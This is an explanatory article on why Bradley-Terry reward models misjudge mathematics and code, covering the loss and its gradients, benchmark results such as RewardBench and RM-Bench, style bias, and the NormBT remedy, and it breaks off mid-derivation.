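# Why Bradley-Terry reward models misjudge reasoning and code

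## How a Bradley-Terry reward model is trained and tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. In best-of-N selection, developers of large language models sample several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to train another language model to produce answers that score well. The most common reward models learn from comparisons, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one labeled. The formula that turns comparisons into scores comes from statistics and is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

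Bradley-Terry reward models are good at telling a helpful chat reply from a poor one, or a refusal from compliance with a dangerous request. They are less reliable on mathematics and code, where they often score a wrong solution above a correct one. Researchers disagree about which part of the procedure is responsible. Some blame the training formula and some the labels. Others think the model does too little computation before producing a score, or that comparisons are the wrong supervision for questions with a right answer.

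### Where the pairs come from

Reward models exist because nobody knows how to express what people want from an answer as a function that a computer could optimise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes preference data as the proxy for that function.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes how human raters produce such data. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers from two variants of the model, and had to pick one, then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons. Other teams ask for rankings. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

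A language model can replace the human annotator. The developer gives it the prompt, both answers and instructions for judging, and records its choice as the label. According to Lambert, developers do this largely because human labels are expensive.

For some tasks, developers can label answers without asking people which they prefer. A developer can run two programs on the same tests, then label the one that passes as chosen and the one that fails as rejected. The label then records functional correctness, meaning whether the code does what the prompt asked, to the extent that the tests check this. For mathematics, the developer can compare each final result with a known solution. Lambert points out that a model trained on correct and incorrect answers in this way is still a Bradley-Terry model, because the loss is the same.

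Every training pair, whatever its source, contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The loss therefore treats a pair where one reply is merely friendlier the same way as a pair where one program works and the other crashes.

### From text to a single score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers at each position. In ordinary use a last layer converts that vector into a score for every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers remove this layer and attach a linear layer with a single output, which usually reads the vector at the final token of the answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) writes the result as

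$$r(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y) + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h$ the vector, $w$ a list of weights and $b$ a constant. The layer multiplies each number in the vector by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. Training sets $w$, and normally adjusts the whole language model underneath as well.

The model scores an answer without writing anything first, so it can catch an error in a proof only if $h$ contains evidence of that error by the last token. Generative reward models write out a judgement before scoring. A Bradley-Terry model is trained on pairs of answers but can score a single answer.

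### The probability, the loss and the correction

Ernst Zermelo proposed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 as a way to rate competitors in tournaments. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. For example, a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores.

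For a reward model the competitors are answers. Call the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected answer the score gap, $d$. The modelled probability that the chosen answer wins is

$$P = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

$$L(d) = -\log \sigma(d) = \log(1 + e^{-d}).$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs, which amounts to making the observed labels as probable as possible. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap is

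$$\frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - 1.$$

It is always negative, so a wider gap always means a lower loss. Its size, $1 - \sigma(d)$, is the probability that the model gave to the wrong winner, and it sets how hard the pair pushes on the gap. Three cases:

| Score gap | Probability that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Size of the correction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
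| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 gets about 7.4 times the correction of a pair that it ranks correctly by 2. The correction never exceeds 1, so a gap of −10 gets only a slightly larger correction than a gap of −2. It also never reaches zero, so correctly ranked pairs continue to affect the model throughout training, though less and less.

These figures describe the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap, $d$. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) write the gradient with respect to the model's parameters as $\sigma(d) - 1$ times a second factor, the gradient of the score gap with respect to those parameters. They link this factor to representation distance, the distance between the final-layer vectors of the two answers, so two pairs with the same gap can change the model's parameters by very different amounts.

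### What the formula assumes and leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a pair with scores of 5 and 3 has the same loss as a pair with scores of −40 and −42. Adding a constant $b$ to both scores changes nothing, which means that comparisons identify the scores only up to an additive constant (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Since the two answers in a training pair normally share a prompt, that constant could differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that an answer is correct, and if all eight candidates for a problem are wrong, one of them still gets the highest score.

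The arbitrary level of the scores doesn't affect best-of-N, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to get the order right for this kind of use. Developers who want a stable zero can add a term that penalises the squared sum of the two scores. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation of a widely used training library, describes this option, which is off by default.

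The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties, so annotators must pick a winner. Statisticians have had extensions for ties since the 1960s, but the standard reward-model loss leaves them out. If the reward model scores two answers equally and an unsure annotator picks either one, the loss pushes the gap between their scores away from 0 with a gradient of magnitude 0.5.

Under the formula, the gap measures how reliably one answer beats the other. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The average loss over their labels is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, at a gap of about 0.85. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The calculation ignores how much the text of the two answers differs, so when tests always favour a working program over a broken one, the ideal gap is very large even if the bug is a single character.

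Real datasets seldom hold 100 labels for one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public arena that uses the same formula to rank whole chatbots. In the arena data they cite, 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. An answer in a reward-model dataset is typically compared with one other answer, once. That is far too little data to estimate a separate strength for every answer, so the model has to compute the score from the text. What it learns from one pair affects how it scores other pairs only through features it finds in both.

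Finally, giving each answer a single score implies a consistent order, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Fang and colleagues give the standard counterexample, rock-paper-scissors, whose results no set of scores can reproduce. Human taste may well contain such cycles, but correctness alone doesn't create them because a right answer beats every wrong one. This assumption is therefore unlikely to cause failures on code.

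### Two quantities under one name

Papers on reward models use "margin" for two things. One is the gap between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, called the score gap, which changes throughout training. The other is preference strength, which is how much better the labeller said the chosen answer was. Preference strength is part of the dataset, if it was recorded at all, and training does not change it.

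Xie and colleagues use "margin" in both senses, once for a model that misranks a pair "by a large margin" and again for the difference between two ratings. The Hugging Face documentation is easier to misread. Its sample code computes a margin by subtracting the rejected answer's "score" from the chosen answer's, but those scores are ratings from the dataset, so the result is preference strength.

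Both quantities can appear in one loss. Meta's researchers subtracted a number $m$ from the score gap when they trained the reward models for Llama 2, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d - m).$$

In Lambert's example, a labeller rates the chosen answer 5 and the rejected one 2, so $m = 3$. If the score gap is 2, the plain loss applies a correction of 0.119, as in the table. With $m = 3$ the correction rises to 0.731, about six times as much, because the gap is still smaller than the preference strength. Lambert notes that it is more common to discard preference strength and record only which answer won.

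### A near-identical pair

Much of the dispute concerns pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, though they differ by only a few tokens or one step. Xie and colleagues give a clear example in their appendix. The task is to write a Go function, `LargestPrimeFactor`, that returns the largest prime factor of a number `n`, where `n` is greater than 1 and not prime.

Both answers define the same helper, `isPrime`, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root of its input. Both then set `largest` to 1 and loop over every `j` from 2 to `n`, replacing `largest` whenever `j` passes a test and exceeds the current value. They differ in one letter of that test:

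```go
if n%j == 0 && isPrime(j) {   // chosen
if n%j == 0 && isPrime(n) {   // rejected
```

The chosen version checks whether `j` divides `n` and whether `j` is prime. For 13,195, which is 5 × 7 × 13 × 29, it accepts those four factors in turn and returns 29. The rejected version checks whether `n` is prime instead of `j`. The prompt excludes prime values of `n`, so this condition is always false and the line that updates `largest` never runs. The function therefore returns 1, which is not prime, for every input the prompt allows. The two versions would agree only if `n` were prime.

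To find the bug, a reader has to notice which variable is passed to the helper and connect that with a condition in the prompt. The code's layout, length and style don't reveal the bug. Xie and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model that failed to rank this pair correctly.

### Pairwise accuracy

That pair comes from RewardBench, a test set for reward models that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The reward model scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that count as wins, and guessing gives 50%.

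Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score gap, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore have very different losses. Only the first of the three gaps in the table counts as correct.

The same accuracy means different things on different tests. On older sets of human preferences, Lambert and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagree with one another. They expect a good reward model to reach 100% on pairs of correct and buggy programs, which have no such ceiling. Scores on small subsets are also noisy. RewardBench has 164 code pairs for each of six programming languages, so the score of a model that guesses would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points on each language, and a score of 55% on Go is hard to distinguish from guessing.

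## What benchmarks show when scores are split by task

RewardBench's reasoning score averages two dissimilar tests, one with 447 pairs of mathematical solutions and the other with 984 pairs of programs. In 2024, several scalar reward models did poorly on the mathematics and very well on the code. Later that year, another test took its programming problems from the same source, and the same models did little better than guessing on them.

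### Mathematics and code in RewardBench

The mathematics problems come from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The chosen answer is the human-written reference solution, and the rejected answer is a wrong solution by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. Lambert and colleagues took the wrong solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions released by OpenAI, and kept only problems on which the model had made an error.

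The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, a set of programming problems in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The chosen answer is a working program, and the rejected answer is the same program with a bug added. Often only one or two tokens differ. For example, one Go function has `isPrime(n)` in place of `isPrime(j)`.

There are more than twice as many code pairs as mathematics pairs, so Lambert and colleagues weight the mathematics pairs more heavily to make each subject count for half of the reasoning score. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (FsfairX) got 77.9% on mathematics and 95.0% on code, for a reasoning score of 86.4%. If every pair counted equally, its reasoning score would be about 89.7%.

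These are the 2024 accuracies, in per cent, of five scalar reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The code column is the average across the six languages.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FsfairX | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 77.9 | 95.0 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 92.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 60.2 | 93.8 |
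| Mistral-7B Unified-Feedback | 97.8 | 50.7 | 86.7 | 55.7 | 92.1 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 98.3 | 57.9 | 86.3 | 55.5 | 93.2 |

On these figures, code is a strength, second only to ordinary chat and ahead of safety. Scores varied little between programming languages. FsfairX ranged from 91.5% on Rust to 97.6% on JavaScript, and the Unified-Feedback model from 90.2% on Python to 94.5% on Go. ArmoRM, which combines ratings of several attributes into one score, scored higher, with 98.7% on mathematics and between 92.1% and 98.2% on each language. By mid-2024, scores on the code half of the test were so high that it could barely separate good models from very good ones.

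The Chat Hard column shows that reward models can do poorly on some chat comparisons. It includes 134 pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction instead of the one in the prompt. FsfairX ranked 52.2% of these pairs correctly. Starling-RM-34B, a larger scalar model, ranked only 31.3% correctly, although it ranked 91.7% of the code pairs correctly. A reward model can therefore detect a wrong variable name but miss that an answer responds to the wrong instruction. The size of the difference between two answers does not by itself determine whether a reward model ranks them correctly.

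### Why the mathematics scores are hard to interpret

In the mathematics pairs, a person wrote every correct answer and a language model wrote every wrong one. Human and machine solutions differ in layout, wording and the number of steps they show, so a reward model can do well or badly on these pairs without checking any mathematics. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain such spurious cues.

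The extreme scores suggest that the cues are strong. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points on 447 pairs. One early reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward, scored 8.7%, and another, based on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, scored 10.7%. Those scores are too low to come from guessing. Most likely, both models consistently preferred the machine-written style, which in this test always belongs to the wrong answer.

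A reward model from the OpenAssistant project with only 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on the mathematics pairs, but between 48.8% and 68.3% on the programming languages. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to judge the same mathematics pairs, scored 67.3%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 61.1%. The small model probably beat them because it favoured some feature of the reference solutions, such as their brevity, that happened to coincide with correctness, not because it understood competition mathematics better.

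A score of 55.7% on these pairs could therefore mean that a model can't tell right from wrong mathematics, or that it has some ability to do so but a preference for machine-written solutions mostly cancels it out. The mathematics column in the table is therefore weak evidence either way. A fairer comparison needs right and wrong answers by the same author.

### Right and wrong answers from one model

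Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built such a comparison. They gave GPT-4o problems from MATH and HumanEvalPack and sampled several answers to each at temperature 1.0, a setting that lets answers to the same prompt vary. Unit tests checked the programs, and known solutions checked the mathematics. For each prompt they kept one correct and one incorrect answer, and dropped the prompt if GPT-4o had produced only one kind. This left 228 of the 984 code prompts and 529 mathematics prompts. (The paper gives 447 as the starting number for mathematics, which can't be right if 529 remained.)

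The incorrect answers are natural errors, made by a capable model trying to solve the problem. One prompt asks for a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong program calls Python's built-in `round`, which sends halves to the nearest even integer and so returns 14 for 14.5. It gives the right result for 15.5 and for everything that isn't a half. In one version of the answer, GPT-4o also falsely states that `round` handles halves as the prompt requires. The planted bug in the Go function, by contrast, made the program return 1 for every valid input.

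In one mathematics prompt, the task is to find where $\tan(\arccos(x^2))$ is defined. The tangent is undefined at $\pi/2$, and $\arccos(x^2)$ equals $\pi/2$ when $x = 0$, so the correct answer is every number from −1 to 1 except 0. The wrong solution contains the correct statement that $\arccos(0) = \pi/2$ but then excludes $x^2 = 1$. A reader following the argument can see the contradiction within two lines, but the solution has the same headings, notation and confident tone as the correct one.

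Liu and colleagues then varied the style. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o strip out the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarise that to make a concise one. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the incorrect answer give nine comparisons per prompt, which they average in groups of three:

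- **Normal accuracy** covers the comparisons in which both answers have the same style.
- **Easy accuracy** covers those in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Hard accuracy** covers those in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

The highest overall score in the 2024 results belonged to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model, at 70.1%. Split by task, its accuracies in per cent look like this:

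| Task | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety, prompt deserves a refusal | 97.2 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Safety, prompt only looks dangerous | 89.6 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| Chat | 33.9 | 80.0 | 94.7 |
| Mathematics | 28.4 | 65.9 | 87.6 |
| Code | 30.7 | 56.9 | 75.9 |

Style hardly affects the safety judgements, where one answer refuses and the other complies. On the other tasks, style changes accuracy by 45 points or more. Even when both answers had the same style, this model ranked only 57% of the code pairs correctly.

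The best of the other models did only a little better on code. Among the twenty models with the highest overall scores, average accuracy on code over all nine comparisons ranged from 49.6% to 59.4%. Across all 36 models in the detailed results, normal accuracy on code ranged from 48.1% to 60.5%. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which is about forty times the size of the Skywork model, scored highest on both measures.

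With 228 prompts, some of these scores are indistinguishable from guessing. Normal accuracy uses three comparisons per prompt, but they aren't independent because they use rewritten versions of the same two answers. The standard error for guessing is between 1.9 points (if the three comparisons were independent) and 3.3 points (if they always agreed). Skywork's 56.9% is therefore probably better than chance, but the Unified-Feedback model's 51.9% may not be.

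Reward models did somewhat better on mathematics. The highest accuracy at normal difficulty was 71.6%, from internlm2-7b-reward, which got 67.0% on the hard comparisons and 75.5% on the easy ones. On code, the same model got 50.0% at normal difficulty, 22.8% on hard and 76.3% on easy. A scalar model with 7 billion parameters can evidently learn to resist style in one subject while still being misled by it in another, which counts against any explanation that says scalar models must fail on all technical work.

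### What a score below 50% means

Hard accuracies of 28.4% and 30.7% look as if the Skywork model preferred wrong answers. A simple calculation gives a milder reading. Suppose a reward model responds only to style and is blind to correctness. Swapping which answer is correct would then change nothing, so if an elaborate answer beats a concise one 80% of the time, the model scores 80% when the elaborate answer is correct and 20% when it is wrong. For such a model,

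$$\text{easy accuracy} + \text{hard accuracy} = 100\%.$$

If correctness has no effect on the ranking, the midpoint of the two accuracies is 50%. A midpoint above 50% means that correctness has some effect, and half the distance between the two accuracies measures the effect of style. Skywork's midpoint is 53.3% on code and 58.0% on mathematics, compared with 64.3% on chat. Its style effect is 22.6 points on code and 29.6 on mathematics. In both subjects, the model's ranking depends slightly on correctness and much more on style, but the model does not favor errors in themselves.

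The direction of the style bias also varies between models, which makes hard accuracy a poor way to rank them. Liu and colleagues tested two 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, trained on the same number of pairs but different preference data. The model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, scored 15.5% on hard code comparisons and 83.9% on easy ones. The model trained on Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers, scored 55.4% on hard and 44.0% on easy, because it slightly preferred the plainer version. On hard accuracy alone, the Nectar model appears to be the better judge of code by 40 points. With style held equal, the two scored 50.6% and 49.1%, so neither could tell working programs from broken ones.

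Most of the models in these results produce a single score. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but this did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues plotted its ratings, right and wrong answers separated clearly only for safety, and overlapped heavily for mathematics and code. Another alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without adding a scoring layer. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the text. On all tasks combined, DPO models beat scalar models trained on the same four datasets by 2 to 5 points. On code with equal style, the differences ranged from 3.8 points in favour of DPO to 1.8 against it, which is within the noise of a test this small.

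### Planted bugs and natural errors

The same five scalar models appear in both sets of 2024 results. For RM-Bench, the table uses normal accuracy so that neither answer has an advantage in style.

| Model | Mathematics, RewardBench | Mathematics, RM-Bench | Code, RewardBench | Code, RM-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FsfairX | 77.9 | 65.3 | 95.0 | 54.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 79.9 | 62.6 | 92.8 | 58.5 |
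| RM-Mistral-7B | 60.2 | 58.0 | 93.8 | 52.6 |
| Mistral-7B Unified-Feedback | 55.7 | 59.0 | 92.1 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 55.5 | 59.4 | 93.2 | 53.7 |

In mathematics, the models' scores are closer together on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, and the same two models lead on both. In code, every model scores 34 to 42 points lower on RM-Bench. A high score on planted bugs doesn't predict a better score on natural errors. RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA, a weaker model, averaged 76.0% on planted bugs, 19 points below FsfairX, but its 54.5% on natural errors was level with FsfairX's score.

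Both tests use prompts from HumanEvalPack, so the drop needs an explanation. Several are possible, but neither paper tests them against each other, so the explanations below are inferences from the published figures.

Comparisons between responses in different styles produce the very low hard scores, but normal accuracy excludes those comparisons, so they can't explain the fall from 95% to 54%.

Some labels may be wrong, because GPT-4o rewrote each program twice and Liu and colleagues describe unit tests only for the original samples. A rewrite could have fixed a bug or introduced one. But faulty labels could explain FsfairX's result only if rewriting had removed the difference between right and wrong in about nine pairs out of ten, or reversed it in nearly half. That much damage is implausible because one of the three styles is the original, tested answer.

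RM-Bench keeps only problems that GPT-4o solves some of the time, and these may also be harder for reward models. That can explain only part of the drop in accuracy from RewardBench. FsfairX misranked 49 of the 984 pairs in RewardBench. Even if all 49 were among the 228 prompts kept in RM-Bench, it would have ranked the planted bugs correctly on the other 179, for an accuracy of 79%. The same calculation gives 66% for the Unified-Feedback model, which misranked 78 pairs. Their actual RM-Bench scores are 54% and 52%, so the kind of wrong answer must matter as well. The two factors could also interact, because when GPT-4o occasionally gets a problem wrong, its mistake may be one that a much smaller reward model would make too.

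A reward model could penalize a planted bug without working out what the program does. It starts as a language model, which has learned what code normally looks like, so it could mark down a call to `isPrime(n)` inside a loop over `j` just because the call is unusual. An error that GPT-4o made by itself doesn't stand out this way, since the right and wrong programs are both typical output of the same model.

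A side experiment by Lambert and colleagues supports this explanation. The score of a DPO model is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model (normally the same model before preference training) and $\beta$ is a constant. A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels out in a comparison. Lambert and colleagues removed the reference model for 14 DPO models, which leaves a score that depends only on how probable the text is. Accuracy on safety fell by between 9.8 and 48.7 points. Accuracy on reasoning barely moved for most of them, with changes between −1.6 and +13.7 points. In other words, the plain probability of the text was about as good at picking the correct solution as the score that reflects preference training,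 and sometimes better.

That result covers mathematics and code together, and the mathematics pairs may inflate it. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so this kind of score favours short solutions, and Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones. But mathematics can't fully explain the result. Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO reached 87.5% on reasoning without its reference model, so even if it got every mathematics pair right, it must have ranked at least 75% of the code pairs correctly from probability alone.

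Memorisation could strengthen the effect. HumanEvalPack is built on the HumanEval problems, which have been public since 2021. If the correct solutions were in a base model's training data, the planted bug would be a change to text the model had partly memorised.

Two independent samples from GPT-4o use different variable names, comments and explanations, and may take different approaches, all of which can change the score. When two solutions differ only by a planted bug, only the bug can make their scores differ. Pairwise accuracy counts the pair as correct if the solution without the bug scores higher, by any margin.

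Liu and colleagues give an example from chat in which an extra clause changed a reward model's score more than a factual error did. The correct answer explains in one sentence that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong version changes only "superposition" to "entanglement". The model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A third version, which kept the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

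The same could happen with code. Suppose a bug always lowers the score by a small, fixed amount, while the other differences between two sampled answers shift the score gap at random, following a bell curve. If the bug lowers the score by one tenth of the standard deviation of those shifts, the model will rank about 54% of sampled pairs correctly, close to what FsfairX achieved. The same model would rank every pair correctly if the answers differed only in the bug. If this explanation is right, the reward models detect bugs in both tests, but a bug changes the score much less than the ordinary differences between sampled answers do.

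The figures are compatible with both of the last two explanations. If reward models respond only to unlikely text, their scores say very little about whether a program works. If they detect real errors faintly, better training might strengthen that signal. Pairing each of GPT-4o's natural errors with its smallest possible repair could help distinguish the two explanations. Accuracy would rise sharply if unrelated differences were the main obstacle, and stay near 50% if the models had been relying on the oddness of planted bugs.

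In these tests, the reward models did far better on programs that differ by a token or two than on programs that differ throughout. Xie and colleagues' model failed on its near-identical Go pair, but the strong scalar models of 2024 judged more than nine in ten such pairs correctly. Programs that differ throughout are also more relevant to best-of-N, because the candidates are independent samples from a model and the wrong ones contain natural errors.

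### Newer and broader tests

More recent benchmarks rely less on pairs with one conspicuous flaw. RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, mostly requires the reward model to find the best of four answers, so guessing gives about 25% and its scores are not comparable with those of the original. PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, has separate parts for human preference and for correctness. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, a paper from September 2026, list results for several reward models on these tests and on RM-Bench. Three older scalar models from their table, in per cent:

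| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, preference | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench, all tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 53.4 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 67.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 58.1 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 62.8 | 60.3 | 67.1 |

On the correctness part of PPE, the three score within half a point of each other, about 10 points above guessing. The scalar models of 2024 scored roughly the same on RM-Bench's mathematics, but reached 90% or more on planted bugs. The preference scores are similar, from 59.6% to 62.8%, but disagreement among human raters limits how high any model can score there.

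Eurus-RM-7b and Starling-RM-34B scored 81.6% and 81.4% overall on the original RewardBench in 2024. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model, Eurus-RM-7b, leads by 12.6 points. These overall scores combine mathematics and code with chat, safety and other tasks, so they don't show what caused the gap.

Benchmark scores also depend on how each team runs the test. Eurus-RM-7b scores 69.0% on RM-Bench in the table by Wang and colleagues and 65.9% in the original results. The questions are supposed to be the same, so the difference probably comes from the set-up, such as how the prompt and answer were formatted. A gap of two or three points between models in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The 40-point drop on code is too large for such set-up differences to explain.

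RewardBench and RM-Bench cover little of what programmers do, because both test code with short, self-contained exercises from HumanEvalPack. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) criticise existing code tests for reward models as elementary, dated and possibly present in training data. They overstate the problem by describing the test pairs as entirely Python, since RewardBench covers six languages, but they are right that the range of problems is narrow.

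Themis-CodeRewardBench has about 8,900 pairs in eight languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. It combines 13 existing and new datasets. Some of the pairs come from single-file changes that developers had merged into GitHub projects, so the code was not written as an exercise. The benchmark separates functional correctness from speed, memory use, readability and security, which makes it possible to see whether a model prefers a program because it works or because it is tidy.

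Paul and colleagues report that existing reward models have limited proficiency on criteria other than functional correctness. The models may also be poor at recognising working code, even if they score well on functional correctness. That category combines HumanEvalPack's planted bugs with pairs from other sources, so its single score has the same defect as RewardBench's score for reasoning. A model could earn much of that score on altered textbook exercises and still misjudge the mistakes that programmers and language models actually make.

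## The view that the loss gives near-identical pairs too little weight

On the usual account, the Bradley-Terry loss concentrates training on the pairs that the model gets wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers models that produce a score or decision in one pass, describes the factor $1 - \sigma(d)$ as "a form of implicit hard-example mining". If this account were complete, the loss would strongly correct the model for as long as the model ranked a program with a one-letter bug above the working version.

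Xie and colleagues argue in a December 2025 paper, which later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that this account leaves out the part of the gradient that depends on the distance between the two responses' representations. If the final-layer vectors for a working program and a buggy one are almost the same, the pair has little effect on training even when the model ranks it wrongly. On this view, reward models learn too much from pairs that are easy to tell apart and too little from subtle ones, and reasoning suffers most because its pairs are the most alike.

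### Where the distance comes from

Because a scalar reward model's score is $w^\top h + b$, the constant $b$ cancels from the score gap, which leaves

$$d = w^\top (h_c - h_r) = w^\top \Delta h,$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. The representation distance is the length of $\Delta h$, written $\|\Delta h\|$. Differentiating the loss with respect to the weights of the score layer gives

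$$\nabla_w L = (\sigma(d) - 1)\,\Delta h, \qquad \|\nabla_w L\| = (1 - \sigma(d))\,\|\Delta h\|.$$

The size of the gradient is exactly the prediction error times the representation distance. Hong, Lee and colleagues published the same formula in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025), seven months before Xie and colleagues did. If a developer trains only a linear score layer on fixed vectors, as in one experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026), the formula gives the size of the entire gradient.

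Suppose a model misranks two pairs by 0.5, so that $d = -0.5$ for both, and one step of gradient descent on the score layer uses a step size of 0.1:

| | Close pair | Distant pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Representation distance | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gradient at the score layer | 0.12 | 1.24 |
| Change in the score gap after one step | 0.0025 | 0.249 |

The model is equally wrong about both pairs, but the distant one produces ten times the gradient and a hundred times the improvement. The improvement grows with the square of the distance because $\Delta h$ enters twice. It sets the size of the change in $w$, and then the changed $w$ multiplies $\Delta h$ again to produce the new gap. For a step size $\eta$, the gap moves by

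$$\eta\,(1 - \sigma(d))\,\|\Delta h\|^2.$$

But the factor of a hundred overstates the disadvantage. A score gap can't be larger than the length of $w$ times the representation distance, so the close pair in the example requires $w$ to have a length of at least 2.5. In the four small models that Hong and colleagues examined, the length of $w$ stayed close to 1 throughout training. At that length, a pair at distance 0.2 can be misranked by at most 0.2, so correcting it takes a smaller shift than in the example.

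A fairer comparison keeps the angle between $w$ and $\Delta h$ the same for both pairs. With $w$ of length 1, the distant pair might have a gap of −0.5 and the close pair a gap of −0.05. One step then closes about 50% of the distant pair's gap and 4% of the close pair's. The model still learns close pairs more slowly, by a factor of about twelve in this example.

The argument is less tight for the language model underneath the score layer, which contains most of a reward model's parameters. The loss pushes the two vectors in opposite directions along $w$, with equal force whatever the distance between them. But the same parameters produce both vectors. When two answers are almost the same text, a parameter change that raises one score usually raises the other nearly as much, so the two pushes mostly cancel. The remaining push depends on the difference between the two vectors' Jacobians, the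 tables of how each number in a vector responds to each parameter.

Xie and colleagues assume that the Jacobians differ by at most a constant, $L_g$, times the representation distance. The gradient for the language model's parameters $\phi$ then has an upper bound:

$$\|\nabla_\phi L\| \le (1 - \sigma(d))\,\|w\|\,L_g\,\|\Delta h\|.$$

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that a distant pair has a large gradient. The assumption also doesn't hold for every model. For example, suppose a toy network has two parameters and outputs the first for one answer and the second for the other. If the parameters are equal, the outputs are identical and the distance is zero, but the gradient isn't zero because training can raise one parameter and lower the other.

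The assumption is most plausible for texts that share nearly all their tokens, such as a program and a copy with a planted bug, because the network does almost the same computation on both. It is less plausible for two independently written solutions that the model fails to tell apart, because their final vectors may be close even though the network computed them in very different ways.

Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between the representation distance and the full gradient of the score gap. It was 0.93 in gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training and 0.93 after some training. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, gradients rose with distance within each group. The distance effect therefore exists in real models, but how much it affects what they learn is an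 open question.

### What NormBT changes

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by a weight that falls as the distance rises:

$$L_{\text{NormBT}} = -v \log \sigma(d), \qquad v = \frac{\mu}{\|\Delta h\| + \epsilon}.$$

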